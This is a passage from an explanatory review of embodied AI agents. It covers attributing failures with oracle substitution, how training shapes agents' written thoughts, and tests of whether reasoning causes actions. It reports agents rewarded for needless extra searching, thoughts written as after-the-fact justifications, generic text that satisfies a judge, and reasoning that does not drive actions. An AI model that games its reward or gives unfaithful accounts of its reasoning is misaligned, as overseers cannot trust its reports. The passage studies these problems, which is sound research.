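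Premature answers can also have different causes. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents write down which answers they still consider possible. On some groups of tasks, the baseline agent had already narrowed its list to one answer in 38 to 72 per cent of its premature answers, which means it had misjudged its evidence. In the rest, its list still held more than one answer, so it was guessing.

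### Finding, remembering and reasoning

*Seeking in Space* (November 2026) tests 23 models on 994 questions about scans of real rooms. The models include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. The agent has 40 steps and keeps its starting image, its eight most recent images and a written record of its movements. The paper compares the agent's score with the scores from an oracle route and a 40-step random walk.

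| Model | Random walk, all images | Random walk, recent images | Own exploration | Oracle route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8 | 43.2 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 61.4 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 75.3 |

People scored 82.5 when they were given the oracle's images but not the camera positions that the models received. The best models can evidently answer these questions from good views, but they score 12 to 32 points lower when they have to collect the views themselves.

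Terra is good at finding evidence, but it has often lost the relevant images by the time it answers. When Terra and a random walk both kept only their recent images, Terra scored 17.3 points higher. It scored 6.3 points lower when the model received all of the random walk's images at once, but the exploring agent had lost most of its own images, so this gap doesn't show that Terra explores worse than a random walk. Terra's score averaged 0.776 on questions whose evidence was still in memory and 0.258 on those whose evidence had dropped out, mostly because it declined to answer the latter.

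The oracle route has the same advantage, since the model receives all the route's images together. Terra's gap of 31.8 points therefore includes forgetting as well as failing to find things, so improving its choice of route might recover little of the gap.

The Claude models instead lost points by stopping too early, after a median of 11 to 17 steps. Even a random walk brings all the evidence into view in 36.7 per cent of episodes by step 20 and in 56.2 per cent by step 40. Most of the points that Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost were due to evidence they never found. In 37.4 per cent of its episodes, Opus answered prematurely after noting that it had never seen a relevant object. Guessing is sensible here because the scoring gives nothing for declining an answerable question.

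The oracle route barely helped the weakest models. Models with special training in spatial reasoning scored at most one point higher with it than with no images. Correcting one component can improve the result only if the other components are good enough to use the correction, so the small gain doesn't show that these models explore well; another component may also be failing.

### Walking past the goal

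Object search makes it easier to separate moving from stopping, because the agent gives no answer and the experimenter can measure its distance from the goal throughout. In *StopWatch* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues traced 3,000 searches for object types that were never goals in training. They compared a policy that receives only images and its past actions with one that also receives correct text about which objects are in view and how far away the goal is.

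| Outcome | Images only | With correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 0.25 m and succeeded | 1,569 | 2,679 |
| Came within 0.25 m but stopped elsewhere | 183 | 0 |
| Came within 0.25 m but ran out of steps | 536 | 139 |
| Never came that close and stopped | 507 | 0 |
| Never came that close and ran out of steps | 205 | 182 |

The policy that received only images came within 0.25 metres of a goal in 76 per cent of searches but succeeded in only 52 per cent. In most of the searches that came this close but failed, the agent walked past the goal and never stopped. With correct text, success rose to 89 per cent and the agent made no wrong stops.

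The share of searches that came within 0.25 metres of the goal also rose, from 76 to 94 per cent. The text describes only the current view, so it doesn't show where to search. But an agent that no longer stops at the wrong object has more time to find the right one. Many of the searches that "never reached the goal" had probably failed because the agent stopped at the wrong object.

The main text of *StopWatch* describes this comparison as the same policy with and without the correct text. According to an appendix, Liu and colleagues trained the policy twice, once with the text and once without. The comparison shows how useful correct text is to a policy that has learned to use it, but it isn't a strict substitution because the weights differ as well as the text.

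The paper also reports a strict test of the finished two-model system, in which the policy stayed the same and only the perception model's text changed. On 2,309 searches, success was 69.6 per cent with the predicted text, 78.6 per cent with corrected distances and 91.6 per cent with the list of objects corrected too. Wrong stops fell from 509 to 69. The evidence that perception is the main problem is still strong, but the split between 9.0 points for distance and 13.0 for recognition depends on the order of the corrections, because distances could be corrected only when the perception model had already listed the goal.

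Liu and colleagues also checked the perception model's output at the decisive moment in each of the finished system's 703 failures. In 241 cases, the agent stopped after the model reported a goal that wasn't in view. In another 183, the model reported a visible goal as closer than it was, and in 62 the agent reached a visible goal but the model failed to report it properly. They classified the failures by inspecting the records, without rerunning the searches, so some searches might have failed even with the error corrected.

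To test whether a component causes failures, researchers can replace it with a better one instead of a perfect one. With the distances corrected, the same policy succeeded in 81.4 per cent of searches when GPT-6 Astra identified the objects, compared with 78.6 per cent with the original perception model. GPT-6 Luna also detected visible goals more often than the original model (89.7 per cent of cases, compared with 77.9 per cent), but the policy's success rate with Luna was 72.9 per cent because Luna reported more objects that weren't there.

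Sometimes the scoring is at fault. The benchmark's official rule could count a stop at a couch as a failure if the annotators had labelled it a sofa. Under that rule, the expert program that produced the training demonstrations succeeded in only 72 per cent of searches. After Liu and colleagues merged equivalent names, changed the success test and removed episodes with faulty annotations, the same program succeeded in 96 per cent.

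### Stopping before getting there

Karim and colleagues trace the failures of AlphaNav, the route-following agent whose stop probability was well calibrated on average. In 34.0 per cent of episodes, the agent stopped without having made any decision within 3 metres of the goal. In only 8.9 per cent did it pass within 3 metres and then fail. When it fails, then, it has typically stopped in the wrong place without ever getting close to the goal, whereas the StopWatch policy typically walked past its goal.

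Lowering the stopping threshold steadily reduced success, from 53.3 per cent at the original threshold of 0.9 to 48.5 per cent at 0.3. Karim and colleagues could calculate this exactly from their logs, because a run with a lower threshold is identical to the original up to the first step at which the stop probability exceeds that threshold. They couldn't test higher thresholds this way, because the logs contain no images from after the agent stopped.

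Retraining the agent with a method aimed at the stop decision cut the calibration error from 0.070 to 0.034. However, the agent still stopped more than 5 metres from the goal in 33.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 32.9 per cent before retraining, and its success rate barely changed.

The likely reason is that calibration error averages over every decision, and most decisions are easy. In about 70 per cent of all decisions, the original agent gave stopping a probability below 0.01. The decisions that ended an episode made up only 3.7 per cent of the total and had an average stop probability of 0.955, yet only 45.4 per cent of them were within the 2 metres that the probability is supposed to indicate. This overconfidence is severe, but it adds less than 0.02 to the average error. Retraining can therefore greatly reduce the average error without fixing the decisions that end episodes.

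The two systems stop wrongly for different reasons, partly because their tasks differ. An agent looking for a towel should stop when a towel is in view and close enough, so a correct description of the view gives it nearly everything it needs to decide. An agent following "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink" also has to know whether it has followed the route correctly, so recognising a sink isn't enough, just as reporting a fire extinguisher wasn't enough for GPT-6 Astra.

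The experimenters also intervened at different points. Liu and colleagues corrected information used in the stop decision, so their result gives some evidence about why the decision went wrong. Karim and colleagues replaced the decision with an oracle that stops the agent within 1.5 metres of the goal. This measures how much bad stops reduce performance, but it doesn't show whether the agent misread the image, lost track of the instruction or relied on some other cue, such as how long it had been walking.

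### When two errors interact

Karim and colleagues also replaced AlphaNav's route decisions, both alone and together with the stop decision. The table shows the success rate of one trained agent in per cent.

| | Agent's own stop | Oracle stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| Oracle route | 84.6 | 99.7 |

The 99.7 per cent result shows that the controller, the software that turns the model's outputs into movements, causes almost none of the failures. The oracle route alone improves success by 31.0 points and the oracle stop alone by 18.9, a total of 49.9, but using both improves it by only 46.1. If adding a correction never causes an episode to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, at least 3.8 per cent of episodes failed but would have succeeded with either correction alone. Those failures cannot be attributed to just the route or just the stop.

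The gain from each correction also depends on which is made first. Correcting the route adds 31.0 points before the stop is corrected and 27.2 afterwards. Correcting the stop adds 18.9 points before the route is corrected and 15.1 afterwards. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over both orders and assigns 29.1 points to the route and 17.0 to the stop, which add up to the 46.1 points gained by correcting both. This is a reasonable way to decide what to work on first, but it doesn't explain any particular episode.

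Correcting one component also changes what the others receive afterwards. When the oracle overrules a bad stop, the agent goes on to see rooms it would not otherwise have seen. If it then reaches the goal by chance, the analysis credits the corrected stop decision. The oracle route also changes the task, because it reveals the destination by leading straight from the agent's current position to the goal, whatever the instruction says.

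Some substitutions may give a model inputs it has never learned to handle. When Karim and colleagues kept only four of AlphaNav's eight stored images, success on 300 episodes fell from 62.7 to 18.0 per cent, and with no stored images the agent never stopped. The missing images may have contained essential evidence, or the agent may have failed simply because it had always received eight images in training.

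### From a failure rate to a single failure

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts oracle substitution to explain one particular failure, which is what the stove robot's owner wants. Its testing system, CanTest, divides a navigation agent into perception, memory, planning and decision, and compares each one's output at each step with what an expert would have produced. When it finds an error in a failed episode, it replaces that one output with the expert's and lets the agent continue from there. If the episode now succeeds, CanTest counts the error as a cause of the failure. If there are several such errors, it attributes the failure to the earliest.

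Suppose a robot mistakes a pantry for a kitchen at step 4 and plans a route into it at step 5. If correcting either error would make the episode succeed, CanTest attributes the failure to the earlier error, in perception. This is useful to an engineer because the earlier error may have caused the later one. But it is a rule for choosing among causes, and someone who wanted a planner that could recover from such mistakes might reasonably attribute the failure to step 5.

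Chen and colleagues took the failures CanTest had found and replaced the faulty outputs with the expert's. Between 81 and 97 per cent of the episodes then succeeded, depending on the agent and the component. They take this as evidence that the expert outputs are accurate. It is weaker evidence that the attributions are right, because CanTest had already selected errors whose correction led to success. The expert also has a full map of the building, which a robot in an unfamiliar home doesn't have.

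An agent that samples its actions may also succeed on a second attempt by chance, with nothing corrected. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 failed 18 route-following episodes in one run. A model that read the logs attributed 11 of these failures to the agent committing to a branch and never turning back. Nine of the 18 episodes failed in all three runs of the same setup, and the other nine succeeded at least once without any intervention. If an investigator had corrected one decision in one of those other nine episodes and the agent had then succeeded, the correction might not have been the cause.

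A better test is to restart the robot several times from just before the suspect decision, with and without the correction. If the stove robot finds the lit burner in two of ten ordinary reruns and in nine of ten when the software delays its stop, the early stop probably did keep it from answering correctly. If the counts are five and six, the investigator learns very little about that failure, even if early stops are the agent's most common fault.

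## How training shapes the agent's written thoughts and its searching

The stove robot's tendency to stop early, and the terms in which it explains its moves, come from training. Rerunning the robot can show that an early stop caused one wrong answer, but not why it has these habits. In training, an agent typically imitates example runs. It may then be trained with reinforcement learning, which makes the outputs from high-scoring runs more likely.

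### Thoughts written to fit a known route

ToolEQA is an agent that writes a thought and some code at each step, and the code calls tools for moving, locating objects and answering. Zhai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning for Embodied Question Answering via Tool Augmentation*, generated about 18,000 tasks from 3D scans of 713 buildings, most of them for training it. They produced each example run in this order:

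1. A detection model records the position, size and category of the objects in the building.
2. GPT-4o writes a question and its answer from these records and pictures of the objects.
3. Software looks up the objects that the question mentions, and A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, computes the shortest route to them. This fixes the direction of every move.
4. GPT-4o receives the current image and the direction, and writes a thought to go with the move.

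Suppose the stove is behind a wall to the left of a hallway. A* sends the robot left because it has the stove's coordinates. GPT-4o receives a picture of the hallway, with a door on each side, and might write "the door on the left probably leads to the kitchen". In a mirror-image house, it would have to write the same about the door on the right. So the thought begins as a justification for a choice that A* has already made from information the trained agent will not have.

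The effect on the trained agent is easier to see in symbols. Let *h* be the history so far, *d* the direction from A*, and *t* the thought. The agent never receives *d*, so imitation teaches it to write thoughts with probability

P(*t* | *h*) = Σ_d P(*d* | *h*) P(*t* | *h*, *d*).

The first factor is how often A* went in direction *d* from views like this one, and the second is how GPT-4o justified going that way. If kitchen tiles are visible through the left-hand door, A* will usually have gone left from such views, and a thought that mentions the tiles refers to a real clue. If there is no clue, the agent may pick either door and write an equally confident reason for it, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

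The trained agent writes its thought before its code, so the word "left" in the thought may well lead the agent to turn left. The thought can cause the move even if the stated reason played no part in choosing the direction.

Zhai and colleagues first filter the example runs with fixed rules, which confirm that each tool exists, has valid parameters and appears at the right step. GPT-4o then judges whether the answer matches the correct one, whether the thoughts written during the search avoid hallucinations, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning and observations. The thought about the left-hand door would pass, because the door is there and could lead to a kitchen. A more revealing check would be to give GPT-4o the same image and ask it to justify going right instead. If that reason were equally convincing, neither would be much evidence for which way to go.

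After training on these runs, a 7-billion-parameter VLM wrote longer thoughts (an average length of 116, up from 90), and more of its tool calls were useful (69 per cent, up from 58). Its score on open-ended questions about unfamiliar buildings rose from 45.1 to 56.1. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning ability is crucial to the task. But the model also learned from the same runs which way to go and which tool to call. Comparing it with a model trained on the same runs without the thoughts would show how much the thoughts contributed.

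### Act3D's thoughts and its reward

Act3D's example runs came from GPT-5.4, which had to explore each scene for itself. It received a question and a starting view, then wrote a thought before each camera movement until it answered. It had no list of object positions, so its thoughts weren't justifications of a route it already knew. After each move, it was also given the limits of the scene and the percentage of the image that contained any geometry, since scans have holes. Act3D doesn't receive that percentage, so if GPT-5.4 turned round because only 20 per cent of the view was filled, Act3D had to learn the turn and the accompanying thought from the picture.

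Li and colleagues kept 5,712 of these runs, all with correct answers. This selection probably favours lucky guesses. A run in which GPT-5.4 wrote "the bin must be behind the desk" was more likely to be kept if the bin was there, so Act3D may have learned to state such guesses with too much confidence.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, Act3D attempts each question eight times from the same starting view. Software gives run *i* a reward *R*ᵢ and compares it with the rest of the group:

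*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*).

The result is called the advantage. Every token the model generated in the run gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a thought, a movement or the answer. A positive advantage makes all of these tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

The reward is

*R* = 0.3*J* + 0.2*E* + 0.05*Jc* − 0.2*F*.

*J* is 1 if a language model judges the answer correct, *E* is 1 if the answer exactly matches an annotated one, and *F* is 1 if the answer is missing or empty. Otherwise, each is 0. The interaction count *c* is 12 if the object in question appears in any of the agent's views. If not, *c* is the number of interactions, capped at 12.

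Suppose the eight attempts at the stove question go as follows, and every correct answer is also an exact match.

| Runs | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct, stove came into view | 1.10 | About 1.4 |
| 2 | Correct after 3 interactions, stove never in view | 0.65 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | About −0.9 |

In one of the best runs, the agent might have written "the kitchen must be upstairs", found only bedrooms there, and come across the stove on its way back. Training makes everything in that run more likely, including the false sentence. It also makes an accurate description of the hallway less likely if it came from a failed run.

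No term in the reward measures whether a thought is true. The judge reads only the question, the correct answer and the agent's final answer. Over thousands of runs, thoughts that mislead the agent should appear more often in failures, so training indirectly discourages them. This indirect pressure doesn't apply to false thoughts that don't affect the outcome, or to plausible reasons for moves the agent would have made anyway.

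### Why Act3D keeps looking

The reward explains Act3D's searching better than it explains its thoughts. Correctness earns up to 0.5, and interaction adds up to 0.60 if the answer is correct. Suppose the robot correctly guesses from the hallway that the stove is off. It earns 0.5 if it answers immediately, but 1.0 if it first makes ten moves without ever seeing the stove.

Li and colleagues want the reward to encourage the agent to gather evidence, and further interactions earn nothing once the relevant object has appeared. But the agent gets no signal that the object has appeared, and the reward doesn't penalize extra interactions. If the agent is uncertain whether it has found the right object, looking again will usually increase its expected reward, as long as it leaves itself time to answer.

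Li and colleagues trained the agent with and without the interaction reward. The reward raised the average number of interactions per episode from 5.1–6.3, depending on the benchmark, to 9.4–10.1. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks from outside the training data, by as much as 6.4 points, but fell by 0.3 to 2.3 points on the three related to it.

An owner who asks why the agent kept looking can therefore find part of the answer in the training setup. The agent may have written "I should check the counter from the other side", and that may have been a sensible thing to do. But it might not mention that training had rewarded it for extra looks, and nothing in its training would have taught it to do so.

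Imitation also seems to have a large effect on how much the agent searches. On ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms, an agent that skipped imitation averaged 2.0 interactions and reached 41.4 per cent accuracy. An agent that began with imitation averaged 8.7 interactions and reached 42.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two agents had different base models and amounts of training. Still, their similar accuracy suggests that many of the extra interactions weren't needed.

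### Evidence that the searching is purposeful

Looking around does seem to help when a question requires a search. Li and colleagues grouped ScanQA questions by how many actions an agent would need to approach the relevant object. They estimated this number from the object's distance and direction from the starting view. The fully trained agent scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the base model on the questions that needed the least exploration and 16.3 points higher on those that needed the most. Reinforcement learning accounted for 10.9 of the 16.3 points, and imitation for the rest.

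This pattern would be surprising if Act3D had only learned to make pointless movements for the interaction reward. It is weaker evidence that the agent can tell which questions need a search, because an agent that looked around nine times for every question would also gain most when the object was far away or behind it. The paper's example episodes are more relevant here, though they are selected. In them, Act3D checks only briefly when the object is already visible and searches when it is hidden.

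These results measure accuracy and movement. They would be just as good if Act3D had written the same sentence before every action, so they are weak evidence about whether its thoughts are true or whether it uses them. Testing whether it uses them requires changing the thoughts and checking whether its actions change too.

### Rewarding the thoughts themselves

Research on other models suggests that rewarding outcomes alone may not keep thoughts informative. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small text-only language models on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each chain of reasoning short at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer. If a cut near the start barely changed the probability, the rest of the reasoning had made little difference. By this measure,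 reasoning became less important during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative to another model, training a model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first.

Something similar can happen in agents that use images. *GTR* (2025) trained VLM agents on card games and simulated household tasks, with rewards based only on the outcomes of their actions. The agents' thoughts quickly lost their variety and stopped relating to the situation, which the paper calls thought collapse. To counter this, *GTR* uses a second model to correct the agent's thoughts at each step of training.

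Act3D's imitation stage may offer some protection against reasoning losing its influence. On eight tasks where reasoning had ended up with almost no influence, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, their measure of the reasoning's causal importance was about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations. Adding this measure to the reward also raised it, with similar accuracy. But a model could solve these puzzles by writing out intermediate steps, which is quite different from guessing what is behind a door.

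Developers can also reward an agent for describing its surroundings accurately. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent write down what it sees and what it expects to see next. In the 3D navigation task, the simulator supplies the true distances and directions of objects, and a language model helps compare the agent's text with them. The software then calculates an advantage for each turn before distributing it over the tokens, so an accurate description can earn credit even if the run later fails. Together, these changes raised navigation success from 79 to 81 per cent and the average score over five tasks from 0.76 to 0.82.

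Some of the agents learned to satisfy the judge with generic text that described little of the particular scene. A stove robot trained this way might write "there is an object ahead, and it will be closer after I move forward", which is true in most kitchens. Asking for more specific text could make it harder to satisfy the judge this way. *GroundingVLN* (2026), for example, links each step of a route-following agent's reasoning to coordinates in the image, partly because free-form reasoning can include invented visual details. An owner could then check whether there is a door where the agent cites one, although a reason linked to the image can still differ from the agent's actual reason for acting.

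### Learning when to write a thought

Some agents write thoughts only occasionally. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *AdaNav*, add a small component to an existing route-following model that decides when it should reason. The component uses the model's action entropy, which is the average entropy of the tokens that specify its next move:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *p*ₜ(*v*),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the output and *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. In failed runs, entropy tended to be high and to stay high. A brief spike was less informative, because successful runs had these too.

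At each step, the component selects whether the model writes nothing, describes the scene, summarises its progress or corrects an error. Early in training, a fixed rule based on average entropy determines this choice. The rule's influence gradually falls to zero as the component learns from a reward for progress towards the goal, minus a penalty for long thoughts.

With one base model, NaVid, this raised success on a standard route-following benchmark from 37.0 to 47.7 per cent, while writing a thought every five steps gave 40.1 per cent. The trained agent wrote an average of 2.5 thoughts in a run of about 55 steps, so most moves have no new thought. An earlier thought remains in the agent's history and may still affect the move. The lack of a new thought reflects the learned selection and the length penalty, so it doesn't mean that the move was simple.

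The decision to write a thought is easier to examine than the thought itself. The component that makes this decision scores its four options with a weighted sum of the entropy history, the current observation and the instruction, so an engineer could calculate how much entropy contributed to each score. The observation's contribution would be harder to interpret.

Ding and colleagues also report that 71 per cent of the thoughts occurred in hard episodes, meaning those that a baseline agent had failed. The agent's preference for thinking in hard episodes may be modest, however, because NaVid alone fails 63 per cent of episodes on the benchmark. If the baseline failed about as often, thoughts spread evenly over all episodes would put about 63 per cent in the hard ones.

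### Training on thoughts without using them

Thoughts in the training data can improve an agent even if its actions never depend on what it writes. Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, tested this with robot arms and simulated driving. They trained three versions of each model:

- In the first, the component that produces actions can read the reasoning the model has just written.
- The second learns from the same text and actions, but its action component can't read the current reasoning.
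- The third learns without any reasoning text.

The second version matched the first on all four benchmarks, and both generally did better than the third. This is probably because learning to predict the text improves the network's internal representation of the scene, which the action component then uses. ToolEQA's improvement after training could have the same cause, with its thoughts contributing little at run time. The result may not fully apply to searching buildings, where an agent may need its own notes to remember which rooms it has visited.

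In tasks that require memory, TacitVLA does keep such notes, and later actions can depend on them. It writes each note while the robot is carrying out the corresponding action, so the note, like 3D-Mem's reasons, comes after the model has chosen that action.

Some route-following agents write no reasoning at run time. *Aux-Think* (2025) found that errors in written reasoning could compound and make navigation worse, so it uses such reasoning only in training. *FantasyVLN* (2026) trains on written reasoning and imagined views, but at run time it goes directly from instruction to action. Neither agent leaves written reasoning for its owner to read, so any explanation the owner asked for would have to be newly written after the run.

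### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Other agents reason before acting, but in lists of numbers instead of words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) trains a model to replace its written reasoning with continuous internal states. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026), a robot's model produces up to two "thoughts" before a sequence of actions, encodes each thought as 128 numbers, and never turns them into text.

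Wu and colleagues want these vectors to be useful to more than the network that produced them, so during training a second copy of the model has to predict the correct actions from the same vectors. This is a limited test because the copy's weights are a moving average of the first model's, which makes the two very similar. On a robot-arm benchmark, the method achieved an average success rate of 64.0 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for a strong existing model. Removing the continuous thoughts reduced success when objects had moved or the goal had changed. These results are some evidence that the vectors help the robot act, although no one can read them.

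Wu and colleagues examine the vectors by plotting them along the few directions in which they vary most. In one test, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The plotted path began like those from runs with the socks on the left and ended near those from runs with the socks on the right, so the vectors evidently carry some information related to the socks' position. But the researchers could interpret the path only by comparing it with runs in which they already knew where the socks were. If the stove robot reasoned this way, its log would contain up to 256 numbers where ToolEQA would have written a sentence about the kitchen door.

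## Testing whether written thoughts drive the action

Anyone can edit a sentence and see whether the robot moves differently, whereas it would be hard to edit a list of 128 numbers to mean "the kitchen is to the right". Such tests come from language-model research in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short and made it answer early, or inserted errors into the reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't needed the removed or altered text.

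Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran tests of this kind on agents that use two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent issues commands to archive log files and must not move a locked one. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45 pairs).

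The reasoning clearly directed the command in these cases. But editing only the statements about the lock changed the command in just one pair, so the commands seem to depend more on the plan in the reasoning than on the facts cited there. In a harder version, a later event reversed the lock and the agent had to work out the new value. Swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

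### A strict standard and a weaker check

The strict standard of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues published in July 2026 can be written as an edit of this kind. If an experimenter overwrites stage *j* of the reasoning *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ with *z*′, a faithful robot satisfies

p(*a* | do(*z*ⱼ = *z*′), *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ⱼ₋₁) = E[p(*a* | *z*ₖ)],

where "do" marks the overwriting and the average is over the later stages that the robot generates from *z*′. The right-hand side contains neither the observation *o* nor the stages before the edit.

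For example, the stove robot might write "there are tiles beyond the left-hand door", then "the kitchen is to the left", then "turn left". If someone changes the middle sentence to "the kitchen is to the right", the robot should then write "turn right" and do so, even though the image still shows tiles on the left. If it turns left anyway, the image has influenced the move without going through the text.

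Testing this for every thought during training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues check whether the parts of a trace agree with one another. For a self-driving car, they compare five pairs:

- the camera image and the description of the scene;
- the description and the justification;
- the justification and the stated manoeuvre;
- the stated manoeuvre and the planned path;
- the justification and the planned path.

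They prove that a faithful model passes all five checks, given a perfect judge. The proof assumes that each stage follows sensibly from the one before. Without this assumption, a robot could imagine a fridge, write that it sees one and drive towards it because of that sentence. The text would determine the move but fail the check against the image. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong with the trace, though not necessarily that the model bypassed it.

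A model may pass all five checks and still choose its action without using the text. For example, a robot that always took the widest doorway could pass if it generated a good reason for each choice.

In driving models, written reasoning can agree with the action without influencing it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, kept the camera images fixed, changed the model's reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved on average. They subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase, since any change of wording can shift the path a little. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

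| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Decision rewritten | Reasoning deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

When AutoVLA writes that it will go left or right, it nearly always does. But rewriting its decision moves the path less than deleting the reasoning altogether, so the presence of text seems to matter more than its content. Alpamayo 1.5 is more sensitive to the content of its reasoning, yet its path ends on the stated side less than half the time. Some of these mismatches may not be real contradictions, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still end up to the right. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast. Of the three models tested, ORION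 had the best agreement between reasoning and action, but its reasoning did not drive its actions. Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement, though its reasoning strongly affected its actions.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues also looked at whether a model's reasoning improves when its driving does. They took 200 samples from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning reduced the sideways error of the path most reliably where the annotator judged the newer reasoning better. But the error also fell in cases where both versions misdescribed the scene, and in some where the older reasoning was better. They call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples split into several groups. They also didn't edit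 the reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether the path depended on it.

They then trained a model called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs. It learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs) was 87 per cent. If *c*(*u*, *v*) is the probability that Pinocchio gives to *v* being consistent with *u*, the reward for a driving model is

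*R* = −(path error) + Σ log *c*(*u*, *v*),

plus a term for using the right format. The logarithm makes one bad link expensive. A single pair with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3, while five pairs at 0.9 cost about 0.5 altogether.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of the resulting model's traces passed all five checks, compared with 57.5 per cent for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert's and 43.4 per cent for one rewarded only for an accurate path. The paper's abstract gives these differences as gains of 4 and 18 per cent, but they are percentage points. The resulting model's path error was just under 4 per cent larger than that of the model rewarded only for an accurate path.

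The paper calls this a gain in faithfulness, but the checks measure only consistency. Gemini also judged the test traces, which favours a model trained with rewards from Gemini's labels.

Another test comes closer to measuring whether the reasoning influences the path. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, then used Gemini to judge whether the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately and for the same reason. The model trained with Pinocchio met this standard in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 per cent, the reported 1.6-fold improvement. Those percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, a difference that could easily be chance.

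### Forcing an action after each step

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, turned early answering into a measure for robot arms. Their robot writes a fixed series of steps, including a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the visible objects, before it produces an action *A*. They force it to act after only the first *i* steps, which gives an action *A*ᵢ, and calculate

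AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. If the final action moves the hand 5 cm forward and the early one moves it 3 cm forward and 1 cm left, the distance is 3 cm. A larger distance means that the remaining steps made more difference to the action.

The distance was small when the robot had to act before writing anything, which suggests that it can often choose nearly the same action without its written thoughts. Duan and colleagues attribute the small distance to the model's origins in OpenVLA, which acts without written reasoning. Larger distances after a partial trace are harder to interpret, because the model isn't used to acting halfway through its reasoning and the interruption itself could disturb the action. They also don't show that the action moved in the direction the later text called for.

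Fast ECoT is mainly meant to increase speed. It cuts the time per step in simulation from about 5.0 to 2.2 seconds by generating the reasoning steps and the action in parallel, each from the reasoning written at the previous time step. The thought logged beside an action may therefore be one the action couldn't have used. If the stove robot worked this way, its owner would have to look at the previous time step to find the thought that might have led to a left turn.

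### Giving a robot the right reasoning for the wrong instruction

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes text before every ten movements. They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the image alone doesn't show which task to do. Software swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box".

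| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

The wrong instruction lowered success by 85.8 points, and inserting the correct reasoning restored 47.8 of them. The insertion raised success on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The inserted text was the only input that named the original goal, so this is strong evidence that the text affected what the robot did. But success remained 38.0 points below the normal rate, and Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that it would come within 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction probably still influenced the robot directly.

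Inserting correct reasoning also removes the wrong reasoning, so the 47.8 points combine two effects. Running the robot with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate them. The insertion also doubled the markers around the reasoning, and Trinh and colleagues didn't measure how that affected success.

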